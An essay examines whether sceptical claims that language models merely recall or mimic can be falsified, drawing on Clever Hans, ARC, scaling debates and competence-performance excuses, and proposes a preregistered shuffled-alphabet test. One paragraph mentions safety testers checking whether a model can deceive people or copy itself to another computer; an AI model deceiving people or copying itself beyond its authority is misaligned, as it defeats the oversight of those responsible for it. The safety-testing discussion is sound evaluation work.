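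Gilestro tabulates nine positions, from Jefferson's to the stochastic parrot, and all nine fail the test of falsifiability. He separately describes stronger kinds of scepticism that can pass it, such as the view that a model's words have no connection to perception and action. His table would be more persuasive if it also included a sceptic who turned out to be right.

Clever Hans, a German horse, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts, the sceptic Oscar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading tiny changes of expression. Pfungst accepted that Hans gave correct answers but denied that he was doing arithmetic,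 which resembles the mimicry trap. However, Pfungst passes Gilestro's tests, because he named the cue and Hans could have refuted him by answering a question that nobody present could answer.

### Changing the test after a machine passes it

Pfungst also replaced a test that the horse had already passed. In 1904 the horse only had to tap the right number, but Pfungst required it to do so without seeing the face of anyone who knew the answer. Few people would call this unfair, because he had discovered how a horse could pass the old test without being able to count.

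A similar change came after OpenAI's o3 succeeded on the ARC puzzles. In 2024, a contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved at least 84% of a hidden set. Soon afterwards, o3 passed that mark on a different hidden set, using more computing power than the contest allowed. Mitchell's group then asked models for the rule as well as the answer in its ConceptARC study.

People given the same question stated the intended rule with their correct answers more often than the models did. The group also found particular cases in which a model reached the right grid by a wrong rule. These findings are reasons to check stated rules as well as answers, so it is fairer to complain that nobody had fixed a pass mark for stated rules than to accuse the group of moving the goalposts. If the standard is the roughly 90% that people achieved, a model that reaches 90% has met it, and anyone who then asks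 for more needs new evidence against the test.

Gilestro's example of an unfair standard is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, who asked six language models and a group of non-experts to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nonetheless described the models' success as an "illusion of knowledge" and the people's failure as the use of different indicators. Gilestro is right that this treats similar evidence unequally. A good deflationary hypothesis may still be that the models had learned the outlets' reputations from the many texts written about them. If so, they should do much worse on outlets that opened after their training ended.

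A critic who drops a criterion should therefore show how a system could meet it without having the ability it was meant to test, and should test people against the replacement too. Gilestro partly allows for this, since he accepts that a single revision can be reasonable. But his demand that sceptics accept the result of whatever test they named is too strict, because it would have bound Pfungst's contemporaries to the 1904 verdict on Clever Hans.

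### Whether a definition can settle the matter

Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, particularly new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. In their Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a similar idea, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that by reasonable standards such systems already exist.

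A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected that a large enough lookup table would also satisfy Gilestro's definition of intelligence. Gilestro's answer to such objections is that nobody could build the table. That is true, but the definition still leaves out how a system achieves its goals, so a system that did everything by retrieval could in principle be intelligent. Someone could accept that language models are intelligent in Gilestro's sense and still say that they retrieve their answers.

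The definition does not guarantee that models qualify, since a model can fail in a new environment. Gilestro also grants that a sceptic may ask whether handling many kinds of text counts as handling a wide range of environments. But accepting the definition means accepting in advance that only behaviour matters in the end. Evidence about mechanism is still useful because it helps predict behaviour in untried situations.

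He has a further argument against people who say that models lack "real" understanding. Let I mean that a system is intelligent in his sense, B its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism. Let E be the extra essence that the sceptic thinks is missing. If E makes no difference to anything we could observe, then

P(B, M | I, E) = P(B, M | I, not E)

and no evidence about behaviour or mechanism can change anyone's estimate of E. The sceptic ends up with whatever estimate they began with. This works against a sceptic whose missing ingredient has no effects. It doesn't touch the claim that a model recalls its answers, because recall has effects, such as failure on altered questions.

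### Excuses for failure

The opposite fault is just as easy to commit. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about what happens as developers train larger models on more data. The weak claim is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It says that loss falls with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, according to a power law:

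loss = a × compute<sup>k</sup>

Early studies found values of k between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. If k is −0.1, ten times as much compute should multiply the loss by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.79. The claim would be false if the loss stopped falling.

The strong claim is that new mental abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model can't plan, a believer can always say that a larger one will be able to.

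Even the suddenness of a jump in ability may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared when they gave credit for nearly correct answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions and use several measures. Their objection would not apply to someone who named an ability, a test and a model size before training began.

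When a model fails a test, its defenders often appeal to the difference between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on one occasion. The distinction comes from the study of people. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists suggested that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

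Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give two conditions that an excuse of this kind must meet. The supposed obstacle must lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. In one of their examples, researchers test grammar either by asking a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often do better by the second method. The first also requires them to comment on grammar, and a system can keep track of grammar without being able to do that.

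*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a base model may be unable to answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, yet still give the correct ending a higher probability than an incorrect one.

An excuse for a model's failure is most convincing when it implies a specific change to the test and the model succeeds once researchers make that change. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

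Too little computation can also be a legitimate excuse for a model's failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal step as many times as researchers allow. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". Given the same sentence, the same model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

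The independence condition is harder to judge. Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures on shuffled-alphabet analogies to trouble with counting, and giving it code to count with restored its score. But people solving these analogies also have to keep track of positions, so counting may be part of the task. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that counting hinders people less than it hinders GPT-4, partly because people can look back at the printed alphabet.

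Tokenisation is a common excuse for models' mistakes, and it can be tested. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. If this is the whole explanation, the model should count correctly when spaces separate the letters. If it also miscounts the apples in a typed list, something else is wrong.

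Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to how many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. The comparison is suggestive, but they concede that people may be less prone to the surgeon mistake. A defender who wants to use the comparison to excuse the models should find out how often people make each mistake, and whether a warning about altered wording helps people and models equally.

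"The prompt was bad" is the excuse most open to abuse, because there is always another prompt to try. A model that guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If someone tries 20 prompts, and the guesses under each are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one prompt produces a score that high. Anyone who finds a successful prompt this way should test it on new questions before crediting the model with the ability.

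### Who has to prove what

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two strategies for arguing that language models have no minds. One is to cite failures on altered tasks. The other is to argue from a model's training, or from how it computes, that a mental explanation of its behaviour is unnecessary or impossible. They find that neither strategy is conclusive.

Failures should lower our confidence in an ability, they argue, unless something else explains them at least as well. As for the second strategy, an explanation based on a model's training makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete and the training explanation is better. Often the two don't compete, because predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logical task. Saying "it predicts the next token" also doesn't help anyone foresee what a model will get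 wrong. They compare it to explaining human behaviour by matter in motion, which would "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing".

They defend a view they call modest inflationism, which holds that people's readiness to attribute mental states to language models is some evidence that the models have them, though other findings could override it. On this view, the evidence can justify attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model if these are understood in an undemanding way, but attributing consciousness calls for more caution. This supports belief in machine reasoning less than it may seem to, because they count "rational deliberation" among the more demanding states. They also point out that the prediction that models will fail on altered tasks comes from a specific hypothesis about superficial pattern matching, not from the facts about training. A sceptic can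 accept nearly everything in their paper and still defend that hypothesis.

There is a reasonable case for treating the deflationary claim as the default. People readily attribute thought to machines, and some users became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Also, recall certainly happens in language models, while people dispute whether reasoning does.

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a strict version of this default, under which behaviour is evidence of a mental ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. He finds this rule in the work of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that models lack a link between words and the world, and in Gary Marcus's criticism of neural networks. He argues that the rule leads to absurd conclusions.

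An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a system can understand language only if it has a certain feature, such as a link between words and the world. We think there is a 20% chance that a model has the feature, and that half of all systems with it understand language, so the chance that this model understands is 10%. If we knew it had the feature, passing a hard language test would raise the chance of understanding from 50% to 80%. Since we don't know, the rule requires the chance to stay at 10% after the model passes. The chance that it has the feature must then fall to 12.5%, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. Passing the test has therefore made it less likely that the model has the feature, and failing would have made it more likely.

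A sceptic can avoid this result by being certain that the feature is absent. The argument then depends entirely on that certainty, so the sceptic should give some evidence for it.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue against any such default. They criticise "Justaism", the habit of dismissing a model as "just" a next-token predictor without saying what ability it lacks. By the same logic, they joke, evolution has made humans "just next-child producers". They add that critics who say "it's just memorisation" often don't show how much the model relied on memory, or explain why relying on memory rules out thinking when humans also do so in reasoning tasks.

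Gilestro says that the burden of proof has moved to people who flatly deny that models are intelligent, though he calls this the most contested of his claims. A sceptic who says that a particular answer came from memory has to support that claim, but doesn't have to show that models lack intelligence.

Looking for a default explanation seems mistaken. "The model recalled it" and "the model worked it out" are both claims about what caused an answer, so both need evidence, as Halina argued about associative learning in animals. The starting probability of each should depend on the question, for example on whether there is reason to suspect that a puzzle was in the training data. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines GSM-Symbolic's results, likewise warns against firm claims in either direction without proper statistics.

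The consequences of a mistake should also affect what people do, but not how likely they think it is that the model reasons. Rushing discusses safety testers who want to know whether a model can deceive people or copy itself to another computer. If they dismiss its successes as pattern matching, they may release something dangerous. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's diagnoses risks crediting the model with an ability it lacks, so it should demand more proof. The testers and the hospital could agree on how likely it is that the model reasons and still need different amounts of evidence before acting.

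### A test that either side could lose

A sceptic can make a deflationary claim testable by committing before the test to a mechanism, the training text it draws on (or some limit on that text), a measure of similarity, the errors to expect, and a result that would refute the claim. An opponent who says that the model reasons should make comparable commitments.

Shuffled alphabets are a good example. In the earlier problem, the alphabet began x, y, l, k, w, so ylk should have changed to ylw. If the sceptic is right that the model relies on familiar problems such as abc changing to abd, the model should tend to answer yll, because l follows k in the ordinary alphabet.

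The researchers write 200 problems, each with its own shuffled alphabet. In 100 "matching" problems, the ordinary alphabet happens to give the right answer. For instance, the new alphabet may keep r after q. In the 100 "conflicting" problems, the ordinary alphabet gives a wrong answer, as it does for ylk. The two sides might commit to the following:

| Commitment | Sceptic | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
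| Mechanism | The model recalls familiar problems and uses the ordinary alphabet, with occasional corrections | The model infers the change and applies it to the printed alphabet |
| Training text | Many problems in the ordinary alphabet, none in these alphabets | The same |
| Similarity | Matching problems are close to familiar ones and conflicting problems are far from them | The same measure, but it should make little difference |
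| Matching problems | At least 80 right | At least 80 right |
| Conflicting problems | At most 40 right | At least 80 right |
| Errors on conflicting problems | At least half fit the ordinary alphabet | Most are one place off in the printed alphabet |
| Result that ends the claim | 55 or more conflicting problems right, or fewer than a third of the errors on them fit the ordinary alphabet | 68 or fewer conflicting problems right |

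The commitment about training text is safe even if the corpus is secret, because a randomly shuffled alphabet is almost certainly not in it. Twenty-six letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> orders. If a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contained nothing but shuffled alphabets, at one token per letter, the chance that it included a particular random order would be about one in 700 trillion.

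The limits in the last row make it unlikely that bad luck would defeat a correct claim. A model whose true success rate on conflicting problems is 40% has about a 0.2% chance of getting 55 or more right, and one whose true rate is 80% has about a 0.3% chance of getting 68 or fewer. If the score is from 55 to 68, both sides should give up their claims, because neither predicted a score in that range.

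The two sides also have to deal with likely excuses beforehand. To rule out trouble with counting, the researchers first ask the model 100 direct questions, such as which letter comes after k in the new alphabet. If it gets fewer than 95 right, they call off the test. They choose the prompt using separate practice problems and put no limit on how much the model writes before answering. People take the test first, with the same instructions and examples. If people average only 70 correct answers on the conflicting problems, expecting 80 from a model that reasons would be unfair, so both sides revise their figures before the model takes the test.

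Suppose the model then gets 30 conflicting problems right, and 45 of its 70 errors fit the ordinary alphabet. The opponent's prediction has failed, and the sceptic's risky prediction has come true. If only 5 of the 70 errors fit, both predictions have failed, and the model is making most of its errors for some other reason. If the model gets 85 right and all 15 errors fit the ordinary alphabet, the sceptic's claim about its successes is false. The errors would still suggest that recall sometimes interferes with a method that usually works.

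A sceptic who loses may suggest that the model has learned from the many lists in its training text how to find the next item in any list. That may well be true, and the sceptic can test it with new commitments and new problems. But a model that can infer a rule from one example and apply it to any list has a general method for this kind of problem, as the opponent claimed.
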